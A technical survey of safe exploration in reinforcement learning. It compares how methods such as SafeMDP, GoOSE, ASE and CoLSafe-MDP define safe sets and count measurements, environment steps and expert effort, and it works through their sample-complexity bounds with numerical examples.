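# Sample efficiency of safe exploration methods in reinforcement learning

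## Safe sets, and how interactions and expert effort are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or some other system, learns by trying actions and observing what follows. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many trials it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Most algorithms of this kind learn from failures as readily as from successes. Failures are harmless in a video game, but they can be expensive when the agent is flying a helicopter. In safe exploration, the agent must avoid failure while it is still learning. It may go only where it has reason to expect safety, and it must enlarge that region as it explores. A method's sample efficiency depends on how many actions and measurements it needs to enlarge the region and, where a human expert helps, how much work the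 expert does.

Papers on safe exploration report sample efficiency in different units and define "safe" differently, so comparing two results requires accounting for both differences.

### A rover on unknown terrain

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simulates a rover crossing a digital model of real Martian terrain. The rover's limits are taken from the Mars Science Laboratory, which can travel 20 metres before it can get new instructions from Earth and so has to assess the terrain on its own. It can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but on steeper ones it fails and may be damaged.

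The terrain is divided into one-metre squares. The rover's state is the square it stands on, and its actions in each state are up, down, left and right. The transition map gives the square each action leads to. In this example the map is trivial and the rover knows it from the start. In other problems an action's outcome is partly random, and the map gives a probability for every possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. States, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

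The rover does not know the heights of the terrain and learns about them from noisy measurements along its way. As a precaution, the experimenters set the slope limit at 25 degrees instead of 30, so a one-metre step counts as safe if it climbs no more than about 47 centimetres. The rule restricts climbing but not driving downhill, which matters because the terrain includes a crater that the rover can enter but cannot leave.

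### Safe sets, and ways in and out of them

The safe set is the set of states that the agent can use without breaking the safety constraint. The safe seed is the part of this set that the agent knows to be safe before learning starts, for instance a patch of flat ground at the landing site. As data come in, the seed grows into the certified safe set, also called the pessimistic safe set, which contains the states that the measurements so far show to be safe with high probability. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) also track a larger set, the optimistic safe set, which contains every state that the data have not yet ruled out.

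A new state has to pass three tests before it may join. The first concerns the constraint itself. Write $r(s)$ for the safety quantity at state $s$, $h$ for the limit it must stay above, $\epsilon$ for the accuracy to which the agent knows $r$, and $L$ for the most that $r$ can change per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant). If $S$ is the set already known to be safe, the state $s$ passes when some $s'$ in $S$ satisfies

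$$r(s') - \epsilon - L\,d(s,s') > h,$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two. Suppose a measured square lies 0.30 above the limit, the accuracy is 0.05 and $L$ is 0.1 per metre. Then that one square vouches for everything less than 2.5 metres away.

The other two tests concern movement. Reachability requires that some action lead from $S$ to the new state. Returnability requires a path of safe states from the new state back to $S$. Turchetta and colleagues apply all three tests repeatedly until no more states can be added. The result is the largest set that any algorithm can certify from that seed at that accuracy. It excludes a safe plateau surrounded by cliffs, because no safe path leads there.

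Without the returnability test, the other tests would let the rover drive into the crater, because the way in is downhill and breaks no rule. Once at the bottom, the rover may be able to drive around on level ground until its battery runs out, but it will never measure any more of the terrain outside. Other traps can end in actual failure. A small graph in the 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues includes a state that passes the constraint test but whose only exit leads to a state that has not been certified as safe. An agent that enters the first state must eventually risk entering the second.

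The idea goes back to Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), who observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a skier who enters a valley with no lift. They therefore allow only policies under which the agent, if recalled at an arbitrary time, can return home with at least a chosen probability. A move can be unsafe even when a way home exists. In one of their counterexamples, two maps are equally likely and each has a way back, but through a different state. They class going in as unsafe because the agent doesn't know which way back to take.

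Another of their counterexamples shows that a state or action may not be safe or unsafe in itself. Two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at the 0.8 level and the other is certain to reach a dead end. Safety also depends on how often the agent returns to that state. Some later methods therefore build the safe set out of policies. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with at least one policy that already meets the constraint, and adds a new policy when it is close enough to a member that meets the constraint with a margin. This assumes much more than an initial set of safe states does, because it requires a controller that already works.

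*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does not use returnability and instead defines the safe region as the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without failing. A level crater floor is safe under this definition, because the rover can circle there indefinitely, but not under the returnability definition. Two methods that use different definitions can therefore each explore "the whole safe set" of the same terrain and cover different ground.

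### Two meanings of safety during learning

In the rover problem, safety means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent never makes an unsafe move, at any step of the whole learning run:

$$\Pr\big[\,r(s_t) \ge h \ \text{for all } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Much of the literature uses a different form, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The agent receives a safety cost $c$ alongside the reward, and the constraint limits the expected total over an episode, that is, one run of $T$ steps from start to reset:

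$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

As and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for getting closer to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for every collision.

Policies with the same average number of failures can have different probabilities of failure. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode. A policy that collides once in every tenth episode meets this limit exactly, and so does one that collides ten times in a single episode out of every 100, but their failure probabilities are 10% and 1%. A limit on the average can still bound the probability of failure. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard inequality that the probability of any unsafe visit is at most the expected number of unsafe visits. With a limit of 0.1, at most one episode in ten contains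 a collision. With a limit of 5, the inequality gives no useful bound, and every episode may contain one. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise show that a suitable choice of cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure, though the two formulations are not equivalent.

Oh and colleagues consider this sufficient reason to abandon the CMDP where a failure would be catastrophic, and they require a failure probability of exactly zero. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also concerns constraints that must hold almost surely, even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as settings where such constraints apply at each step.

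The two traditions also differ in when the safety guarantee takes effect. Wachi and colleagues tabulate which algorithms carry a guarantee during training and which only after convergence. Of the online methods they list under the expected-cost form, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. Among those that require safety at every step with a fixed limit, all but one have such a guarantee. As and colleagues raise the same problem with theoretical work. They say the papers that bound sample complexity (the number of interactions that suffices for a stated accuracy and confidence) for CMDPs with finitely many states give up safety during learning.

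So a count from a CMDP paper often measures how much experience an agent needs to find a good policy that respects the limit, when it is allowed to break the limit while learning. A count from a rover-type paper is the number of measurements needed to map the safe ground without ever leaving it. The ratio of these two counts is meaningless.

Converting one count into the other does not work well either. An agent could lower the failure probability by setting a tiny cost limit, but if it can judge only from whole episodes, it needs many of them to check that the probability is tiny. To be 95% confident that a fixed policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes, one needs about 300 episodes without a failure. That 1% is also a rate per episode, so it amounts to ten expected failures over 1,000 episodes of learning, while $\delta$ in the rover problem covers the entire run.

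### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

No method can stay safe without some prior knowledge or assumptions. Turchetta and colleagues gave two reasons in 2019. An agent that doesn't know any safe initial decisions may fail at the first step. And if the constraint has no regularity, the agent cannot infer anything about a state without trying it.

If the ground can have any height anywhere, the rover cannot expand its safe set without risking failure. For any square it has not visited, there are two possible terrains that agree on every visited square, but the new square is level with its neighbours in one and the top of a cliff in the other. The rover's data are identical in both, so it behaves identically in both. If it ever drives onto the new square, it fails in one of them, so it can guarantee safety only if its safe set never grows. Neither more data from the visited squares nor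 a better algorithm would change this.

Methods differ mainly in how they rule out the cliff. Some assume that height changes smoothly, which lets the agent extrapolate from an initial set of states known to be safe. Others use a model of the dynamics, from a simulator or earlier data, to predict where an action leads before the agent tries it. An expert can also identify the square as a cliff, or the agent can find out by driving there.

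In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study an agent that has no prior knowledge and receives only a signal of 1 when damage occurs and 0 otherwise. They accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable and try to limit their number. This seems sensible for a cheap robot in a padded room, where accidents do little harm.

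These sources of knowledge overlap. A learned model also needs regularity assumptions. For example, As and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the cost change smoothly, and they still need an initial set of safe policies, without which they consider ensuring safety unrealistic. Methods that use an expert rely on the expert to know what is safe, and theoretical papers in which an agent asks a mentor for help typically assume that the mentor's own policy is safe.

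### What "model-free" leaves out

Authors use the term "model-free" loosely. Strictly, a model-free method has no transition map or simulator and learns no model of the dynamics. It may still learn other things from experience, such as an estimate of a policy's cumulative cost, as long as it does not predict next states.

Several methods described as model-free fail this test. Oh and colleagues describe their subject as safe model-free reinforcement learning, but they assume a perfect safety filter, a component that overrides an action exactly when it would take the agent out of the largest safe region. To build one, somebody has to work out which states every action can lead to, which is most of what a model contains. Mestres and colleagues' update rule is strictly model-free because it uses only sampled runs. Their humanoid and drone results are not, because the policies were learned in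 simulation and ran on the hardware without further training.

The method of Castellano and colleagues is one of those that do pass. They say unsafe events are inevitable because the setting is model-free, but the lack of prior knowledge seems a better explanation. According to As and colleagues, some methods tune a controller's parameters directly, without a model of the dynamics, and guarantee safety throughout. These methods start from safe parameter settings, assume smoothness, and work only for simple controllers with few parameters.

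Certified expansion on a known map is at the other end. SafeMDP, the algorithm that drives the rover, belongs to this family. Its assumption that transitions are known and deterministic is common in the early work. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) lists previous studies of unsafe states under constraints that apply at every step, and in all of them each action led to a single known state.

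| Method family | What the agent starts with | What tells it about unvisited states |
|---|---|---|
| Certified expansion on a known map | Transition map, safe seed, smoothness assumption on the constraint | Measurements nearby, extended by smoothness |
| Model-free constrained learning | Cost signal and limit; in some methods a safe first policy | Violations, or smoothness across similar policies |
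| Learned-model methods | Safe seed of policies or a backup policy, smoothness assumptions on the dynamics, often earlier data or a simulator | Predictions of the learned model, with a margin for its uncertainty |
| Expert-guided methods | Demonstrations, or an expert who answers, labels or takes over | The expert |

### The counts

An environment step is one action and the transition that follows. A safety measurement is one noisy reading of how far a visited state is from the safety limit. Turchetta and colleagues index the two separately and expect far more steps than measurements, because for each measurement their rover drives to the most informative safe square, which may be at the other end of the explored region. A bound on measurements alone therefore doesn't cover the steps between them. If 500 measurements each require a drive of 20 squares, the rover takes 10,000 steps.

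Other papers count episodes. As and colleagues bound the number of episodes until the policy is nearly optimal, and Mestres and colleagues bound the number of sampled runs each policy update requires. Converting either bound to environment steps requires multiplying by the episode length, and the second must also be multiplied by the number of updates.

A violation is a visit to an unsafe state, or a breach of the constraint, during learning. In a CMDP the constraint applies to an average, so a single collision may not breach it, and a breach may not be visible in any single episode. Castellano and colleagues use a related count, exposure. In the simplest version of their problem, the agent chooses among slot machines, some of which occasionally do damage, and exposure is the number of times it pulls an unsafe machine, whether or not damage results. A machine that does damage on one pull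 in fifty adds an average of fifty to the exposure by the time it first does damage, when the violation count, if it includes only damage, is one.

Expert effort is all the work that a method requires from an expert. A demonstration is a complete run that the expert performs. A query is a request by the agent for the expert's action or safety judgement in one situation, and a label is the same kind of judgement made later on a recorded state. In an intervention, the expert takes control from the agent for a stretch of steps. Expert effort also includes time spent watching, which is easy to forget. If an expert supervises 10,000 steps and takes control for 30 of them, the effort is 10,000 steps of watching and 30 of intervention.

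The unit used to count expert effort can decide which method appears more efficient. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) compares two ways of copying an expert. In behaviour cloning, the agent trains only on finished demonstrations. In interactive methods such as DAgger, the agent acts and the expert annotates the states it reaches. When each complete trajectory counts as one unit, earlier results show that in general no method can improve on behaviour cloning. When each annotated state counts as one unit, an interactive method that asks about a single state per round provably needs less expert effort than behaviour cloning, at least where the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. A 200-step trajectory is one unit under the first count and 200 under the second. Both counts are valid, and which is fairer depends on whether the expert finds it harder to demonstrate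 a whole trajectory or to annotate 200 separate states, which is an empirical question.

Counts of interactions and expert effort usually leave out several kinds of preparation. One is training the expert, which means teaching a person to take over smoothly or, in a simulated study, training the program that stands in for the person. Another is producing a backup policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that falls back on a cautious policy whenever the estimated cost gets too close to the limit. That policy comes from earlier data or from a simulator, and the count of online episodes begins once the policy exists, so it excludes the work of collecting the data, or of building the simulator and establishing how far it departs from reality.

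The same method assumes known smoothness constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost, which are hard to obtain in practice. Doubling $L$ in the rover calculation above reduces the distance at which a measurement can certify a square as safe from 2.5 metres to 1.25, so the agent needs more measurements. If $L is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Even with one-metre terrain data, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the settings that govern how far their rover generalises from one height to the next before it explored both safely and usefully. If such tuning uses data from the environment, those data should be counted.

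Someone must also design the cost signal. As and colleagues assume that the cost function is known, and the damage signal of Castellano and colleagues requires a sensor that recognises damage. Wendl and colleagues note that one earlier method requires a manual reset of the system at every time step, and another requires an emergency stop that can in effect freeze the system in any state. A rover on level ground could perhaps have such a stop, but a helicopter has neither the stop nor the reset.

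## Bounds for an agent that grows a certified safe set on a known map

SafeMDP, the algorithm that drives the Martian rover, has a bound on the number of measurements the agent needs to find, with high probability, all the safe ground it can reach. Turchetta and colleagues believed this was the first such result for a Markov decision process with a safety constraint. Most later algorithms of this type reuse SafeMDP's components.

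SafeMDP takes the complete transition map as input and has to learn only the safety quantity $r(s)$ in each state, so it is not model-free.

### How SafeMDP enlarges the safe set

SafeMDP predicts $r$ with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel $k(s,s')$, which gives the covariance between the safety values of two states and so expresses how quickly safety can change with distance. A measurement in one state shifts the prediction there and, to a lesser degree, in the states around it. After $t$ readings $\mathbf{y}_t$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the predicted mean and variance are

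$$\mu_t(s) = \mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}_t(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(s).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_t(s)$ lists the covariances between $s$ and the measured states, and $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the covariances among the measured states themselves.

From these SafeMDP computes a confidence interval for every state, $\mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)$, where $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the agent is. It intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones for that state, so the bounds can only tighten and a certified state stays certified. Call the lower end $l_t(s)$ and the upper end $u_t(s)$. In the constraint test, the lower end takes the place of $r(s') - \epsilon$, so a state $s$ passes if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies

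$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Suppose an agent is in the last certified cell of a row, the safety threshold is $h = 0$, and the safety value changes by at most $L = 0.2$ per cell. The agent estimates the safety value of its cell at 0.5. If the estimate is accurate to within 0.1, the lower bound is 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 per cell gives bounds of 0.2 for the next cell and 0 for the one after, so both can be certified because neither bound is below $h$. If the estimate is accurate only to within 0.3, the lower bound is 0.2 and only the next cell can be certified.

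Adding that one extra cell takes about nine times as many measurements, because the error must fall to a third and the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. With a noise level of 0.45 and an interval of two standard errors on each side, 9 readings bring the error down to 0.3 and 81 bring it down to 0.1. The agent could instead take 9 readings, step into the new cell and take 9 more there, for a total of 18, provided the margin in that cell is also 0.5.

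Where the margin is smaller, the agent needs more readings to certify even the next cell, because the lower bound has to be at least 0.2. In a corridor with a margin of 0.35, the error can be at most 0.15, which takes 36 readings per cell. With a margin of 0.25, the agent needs 324 readings per cell. With a margin of 0.2 or less, no finite number is enough, even though every cell in the corridor is safe. An agent that settles for coarse accuracy may therefore never get through a corridor with a small margin.

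SafeMDP then keeps only the passing states that are both reachable and returnable. A state is reachable only if it is one action away from the previous safe set, so in the corridor the farther of the two new cells cannot be added until the next iteration. To find the returnable states, SafeMDP starts with the previous safe set, adds every passing state that has an action leading into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes at most as many rounds as there are states. The whole calculation uses the map and requires no environment steps, whereas an agent that has to learn how to return from experience does need them.

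The agent next measures at an expander, which is a certified state $s$ where $u_t(s) - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$ for at least one uncertified $s'$, meaning the best plausible value at $s$ would certify $s'$. A cell deep inside the certified region usually has no uncertified cell close enough, so measuring there is unlikely to enlarge the safe set. SafeMDP sends the agent to the expander with the widest interval $u_t(s) - l_t(s)$, by the shortest path inside the safe set, to take one reading. Such a path always exists if every seed state is connected to every other by a path inside the seed. A seed of one state satisfies this condition if that state has an action that leads back to itself. Exploration stops when no expander has an interval wider than $\epsilon$.

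This choice does not depend on distance, so it leads to long drives. Turchetta and colleagues accept them in order to learn as much as possible from every measurement.

### The bound on measurements

Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds the reachable safe set within $t^*$ measurements, where $t^*$ is the smallest integer with

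$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $S_0$ | The safe seed |
| $\lvert\bar R_0(S_0)\rvert$ | Number of states in the largest set that an agent could certify from the seed if its readings had no error |
| $\epsilon$ | Width of confidence interval at which the agent stops measuring |
| $\beta_t$ | Caution factor in the confidence intervals |
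| $\gamma_t$ | Information capacity, the most that $t$ measurements can reveal about $r$ |
| $C$ | $8/\log(1+\sigma^{-2})$, which depends only on the noise and grows with it |

Here, "finds" means that the final set contains every state that an agent could certify at accuracy $\epsilon$, and no state outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$. The theorem therefore allows a stretch of the corridor with a thin margin to belong to $\bar R_0(S_0)$ and still stay uncertified.

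The inequality comes from multiplying the most measurements that can pass before the safe set grows by the number of times it can grow. While the set stays the same, every measurement goes to the most uncertain expander. The squared widths of the chosen intervals can add up to at most $C\beta_t\gamma_t$, because $t$ measurements can supply only a limited amount of information. After about $C\beta_t\gamma_t/\epsilon^2$ measurements, the widest interval has therefore shrunk to $\epsilon$, and either the set has grown or exploration is over. The set can grow at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ times, since it gains at least one state each time.

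The product is pessimistic because it counts a full round of measurements for each new state, even though one measurement can certify several states and data from one round can help in the next.

Information capacity depends on how closely the safety values of different states are related. For a Gaussian process, measurements at a set of states $A$ carry $\tfrac12\log\det(\mathbf{I}+\sigma^{-2}\mathbf{K}_A)$ units of information about $r$. Suppose the prior variance and noise variance are both 1 and the agent takes 100 measurements. If all states share one safety value, the measurements carry $\tfrac12\log 101$, or about 2.3 units, because there is little left to learn after the first few. If the agent instead measures 100 unrelated states once each, the measurements carry $50\log 2$, or about 35 units. A kernel for rough terrain is closer to the second case, so the agent needs more measurements.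 On a finite map, $\gamma_t$ eventually grows only logarithmically, so some $t^*$ always satisfies the inequality.

The capacity enters the bound twice, since the theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how rough $r$ can be as measured by the kernel. The required number of measurements therefore grows roughly with the square of $\gamma_t$. It also grows in proportion to the number of safe states, and at least fourfold when $\epsilon$ is halved. If safety depends on the direction of travel, as it does for the rover, SafeMDP adds an extra state for each action in each square. With four actions, that can multiply the number of states in the bound by five.

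All of this counts measurements and leaves out the steps between them.

A second gap between theorem and practice concerns safety. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 for their rover instead of using the value that the proof requires. They say this aims at safety in each iteration, whereas the theorem covers all iterations jointly. In the required value, the factor $300\log^3(t/\delta)$ is about 238,000 for the 525 measurements of the simulated run and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, each interval would extend 488 standard deviations to either side of the prediction. A single height reading with their assumed noise of 7.5 centimetres would then leave an uncertainty of about 37 metres in each direction, on terrain where the limit for a step is 47 centimetres.

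Later papers adopted a much tighter formula for the confidence intervals. In 2019 Turchetta and colleagues used

$$\sqrt{\beta_t} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

in which $B$ now limits the norm of the safety function instead of its square. The factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm are gone. Their experiments still used a fixed value of 3, though, and took the safe set directly from the confidence intervals, because the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate. The experiments on certified expansion thus test the exploration strategy, but they are weak evidence for the proven safety guarantee.

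### Exploring only what a task requires

An agent trying to reach one place gains little from mapping every safe state, so GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), the algorithm in the 2019 paper, learns about a state's safety only when a task requires it. A separate planner, which may ignore safety, proposes a target from the optimistic safe set. If the target is already certified, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by a priority score, such as how short the path from each state to the target would be if everything not yet ruled out were safe. It finds the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the certified safe set could directly certify, and measures at the most uncertain state where such a measurement is possible. It repeats this until it either certifies the target or removes it from the optimistic set. If the target is removed, the planner proposes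 another.

If the goal is at the right end of the corridor, a GoOSE agent with a sensible score does not explore the left end, however uncertain it is. GoOSE also expands the safe set faster than SafeMDP because it repeats the tests until no more cells pass. If each cell's lower bound is enough to certify the next cell, GoOSE admits a chain of $m$ cells in one iteration, while SafeMDP admits one cell per iteration and takes $m-1$ iterations.

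None of this improves the worst case. Turchetta and colleagues prove the same inequality for $t^*$ as in 2016, and it holds for any priority score. If all states have equal priority, GoOSE chooses measurements as SafeMDP does, so a bound that holds for every score must also hold for SafeMDP's choices. A goal can also be placed where the agent must learn nearly everything before it can determine whether the goal is safe. In their simulations, GoOSE needed fewer than half as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first path. This saving depends on where the goals lie, and the bound does not reflect it.

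*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP, which adds a reward that is also unknown in advance. Despite the title, the constraint applies to every state the agent visits, as in the rover problem, and not to an expected total. The agent first expands the safe set much as SafeMDP does. It then stays inside that set and learns where the rewards are, assuming the highest plausible reward wherever it is uncertain. Because the two phases are separate, the agent no longer has to assess safety while it optimises the reward.

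Wachi and Sui's theorem puts one more factor on the right-hand side of the inequality:

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\Gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\epsilon^2}\,D(\mathcal{M}).$$

$\Gamma$ is another symbol for the information capacity. $D(\mathcal{M})$ is the diameter of the map, the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. This factor accounts for travel between measurements, so the bound is now in environment steps. A corridor of 50 cells has a diameter of 49, which makes the bound at least 49 times as large.

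Wachi and Sui give the agent a test for stopping this exploration early. The agent computes the best policy under the assumption that every state in the optimistic set is safe, with uncertified states given their highest plausible reward and certified states their lowest. If that policy stays inside the certified set, expanding the set further cannot lead to a better policy, so the agent starts maximizing reward instead. For example, if the certified part of the corridor contains a cell with a reward of at least 0.8 per step, and no cell outside that part can have a reward above 0.6, the agent has no reason to keep measuring at the boundary.

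With this rule, the policy is still near-optimal after the first $\tilde t$ steps, where $\tilde t$ is the step at which the test succeeds, but the theorem gives no separate formula for $\tilde t$. The agent keeps exploring as long as a high reward may lie just outside the certified set. Wachi and Sui also offer a variant that weights each uncertified state by its probability of being safe. This variant performs better in practice but has no proof of near-optimality.

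### When the agent does not have the map

Two lines of work replace the known map with other assumptions. Methods in both learn a model of the dynamics, so they are not model-free either.

The algorithm of Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, keeps the assumption that each action has one fixed outcome, but the agent doesn't know what that outcome is. A state is safe if the agent can get back from it to the seed, and there is no separate safety quantity. The agent knows that the outcome changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance between starting states and at most $L_a$ per unit of distance between actions.

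Suppose both constants are 1 and a robot on a line once jumped from position 3 with action 2 and landed at 5. If it now jumps from 3.5 with action 2.2, it must land within $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ of 5, so between 4.3 and 5.7. Every earlier jump gives another interval, and the true landing point lies where they all overlap. The robot may jump if the whole overlap lies inside the safe set. No step of this argument is statistical, so the safety guarantee holds with certainty, with no failure probability $\delta$, as long as the two constants are correct.

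Unlike SafeMDP, the algorithm takes distance into account by choosing the action with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty per step, including the steps needed to reach it. However, Bıyık and colleagues prove no bound on how many actions the exploration takes, and they give a reason to expect many. The agent has to explore the boundary of the safe set, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A cube-shaped safe set with ten grid points per side has 36 boundary points in two dimensions, 488 in three and 737,856 in six. A quadrotor's angles and velocities alone make up more than six variables.

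Random outcomes make the problem harder, because one trial of an action no longer reveals every state it can lead to. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) address this case in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* with an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). The agent knows the rewards, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action, so it knows from the start which actions are dangerous in themselves. It has to learn which other actions lead to a state where only dangerous actions are left, such as that of a tightrope walker who has lost her balance but not yet fallen.

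Analogies in ASE let the agent use experience in a safe place to reduce its uncertainty about a dangerous one, much as a tightrope walker can practice on a rope a few feet above the ground. For a pair of actions in different states, the designer specifies which outcomes correspond and sets an upper limit on how much the probabilities of corresponding outcomes differ.

ASE needs several assumptions besides the seed and the analogies:

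- Every outcome that is possible at all has a probability of at least $\tau$, and the agent knows $\tau$. Without this, no finite number of trials could rule out a rare fatal outcome. If $\tau$ is 0.05, then 135 trials in which an outcome never occurs make it 99.9% certain that the outcome is impossible.
- Within any closed and connected set of states, the agent can get from one state to any other within $H_{\text{com}}$ steps with a probability of at least one half.
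- Whenever the agent considers an action at the edge of its safe set, each step on some way back resembles a step that it can already try safely, to within $\tau/4$.

The last of these assumptions is the most demanding. It holds for the tightrope because the practice rope lets the walker rehearse every part of the return. For the rover, the safe ground would have to include terrain much like whatever lies beyond it. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption looks stringent, but argue that without it an agent could get stuck with a safe set too small to contain the best safe policy.

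Under these assumptions they prove a guarantee of the type known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps at which its expected future reward is more than $\epsilon$ below that of the best safe policy is at most of the order of

$$H\,m\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\;\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\rho)}\;\ln\frac1\delta.$$

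Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon$ is now a shortfall in reward, and $\rho$ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. $H$ is a time horizon, of the order of the larger of $H_{\text{com}}\log H_{\text{com}}$ and $\frac{1}{1-\rho}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\rho)}$. It has to cover both the travel between states and the period in which rewards still matter. Finally, $m$ is the number of trials after which the agent stops updating its estimate for an action in a given state:

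$$m = O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{\tilde\epsilon^{\,2}} + \frac{1}{\tilde\epsilon^{\,2}}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\tilde\epsilon}\right), \qquad \tilde\epsilon = \min\!\big(\tau,\ \epsilon(1-\rho)^2,\ 1/H^2\big).$$

When $1/H^2$ is the smallest of the three terms in $\tilde\epsilon$, $m$ grows with the fourth power of the horizon and the whole bound with the fifth.

For 400 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.99, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and with all hidden constants set to 1, the horizon is about 690 steps and the bound is about $4\times10^{23}$. Roderick and colleagues did not aim for a tight bound, and theirs leaves out the benefit of exploring only where the task leads. The theorem shows that the bound grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which was a new result for random, unknown dynamics, but the bound is too large to use for planning a training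 run. Unlike the SafeMDP bound, it counts steps with a poor policy, and an ASE agent may never explore many of the safe states if they offer no reward.

Roderick and colleagues require safety over the whole run because an agent with only a separate safety guarantee for each step will take a dangerous action if the run is long enough.

### A bound worked out in environment steps

The bounds so far contain quantities that are hard to determine, such as $B$, $\gamma_t$ or the hidden constants in ASE. CoLSafe-MDP, a recent algorithm for known maps, has a bound simple enough to evaluate. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) introduces it to save computing time. Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of readings, which is a problem for a rover with a small processor. CoLSafe-MDP instead uses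 the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance $\lambda$ (the bandwidth) of the state being estimated. Each update then takes the same short time however many readings there are.

The rest resembles SafeMDP, with the same Lipschitz rule and the same two filters. The agent goes to the most uncertain expander, which here means a certified state with an action that leads into the uncertified part of the optimistic set. If no expanders are left, it goes to the most uncertain certified state. The proof assumes a known Lipschitz constant, but no separate bound $B$ on the roughness of the safety function.

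If all readings within the bandwidth have equal weight, then after $N$ of them the error in a state is at most

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)}.$$

The first term comes from averaging over places that differ, and more data does not reduce it. The second is due to noise and shrinks as readings accumulate.

For any target error above $L\lambda$, some number of readings $N$ achieves it. Once the agent has selected a state $N$ times, the error there is within the target, so the agent does not select it again. The agent therefore makes at most $|\mathcal{S}|N$ selections. Reaching each selected state takes at most $D$ steps, where $D$ is the length of the longest shortest path inside the safe set, so exploration ends within $D|\mathcal{S}|N$ environment steps.

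Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$. On an open grid of this size the longest shortest path, from corner to corner, has 38 steps. Inserting these values in the formula gives:

| Target error | Readings per state ($N$) | Target selections | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 24 | 9,600 | 364,800 |
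| 0.10 | 97 | 38,800 | 1,474,400 |
| 0.09 | 407 | 162,800 | 6,186,400 |
| 0.08 or less | none suffices | – | – |

For a target error of 0.10, the bound allows up to about 1.47 million steps to explore 400 cells. Lowering the target to 0.09 makes the bound about four times as large, because it halves the part of the error left for noise. A smaller bandwidth would lower the floor of 0.08 but leave fewer neighbouring readings to average.

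The target error also limits the guarantee on the final policy, whose total discounted reward may fall short of the best safe policy's by up to twice the target error divided by $1-\rho$. With a discount factor $\rho$ of 0.99 and a target error of 0.10, the shortfall could be as large as 20. The maximum possible total is 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

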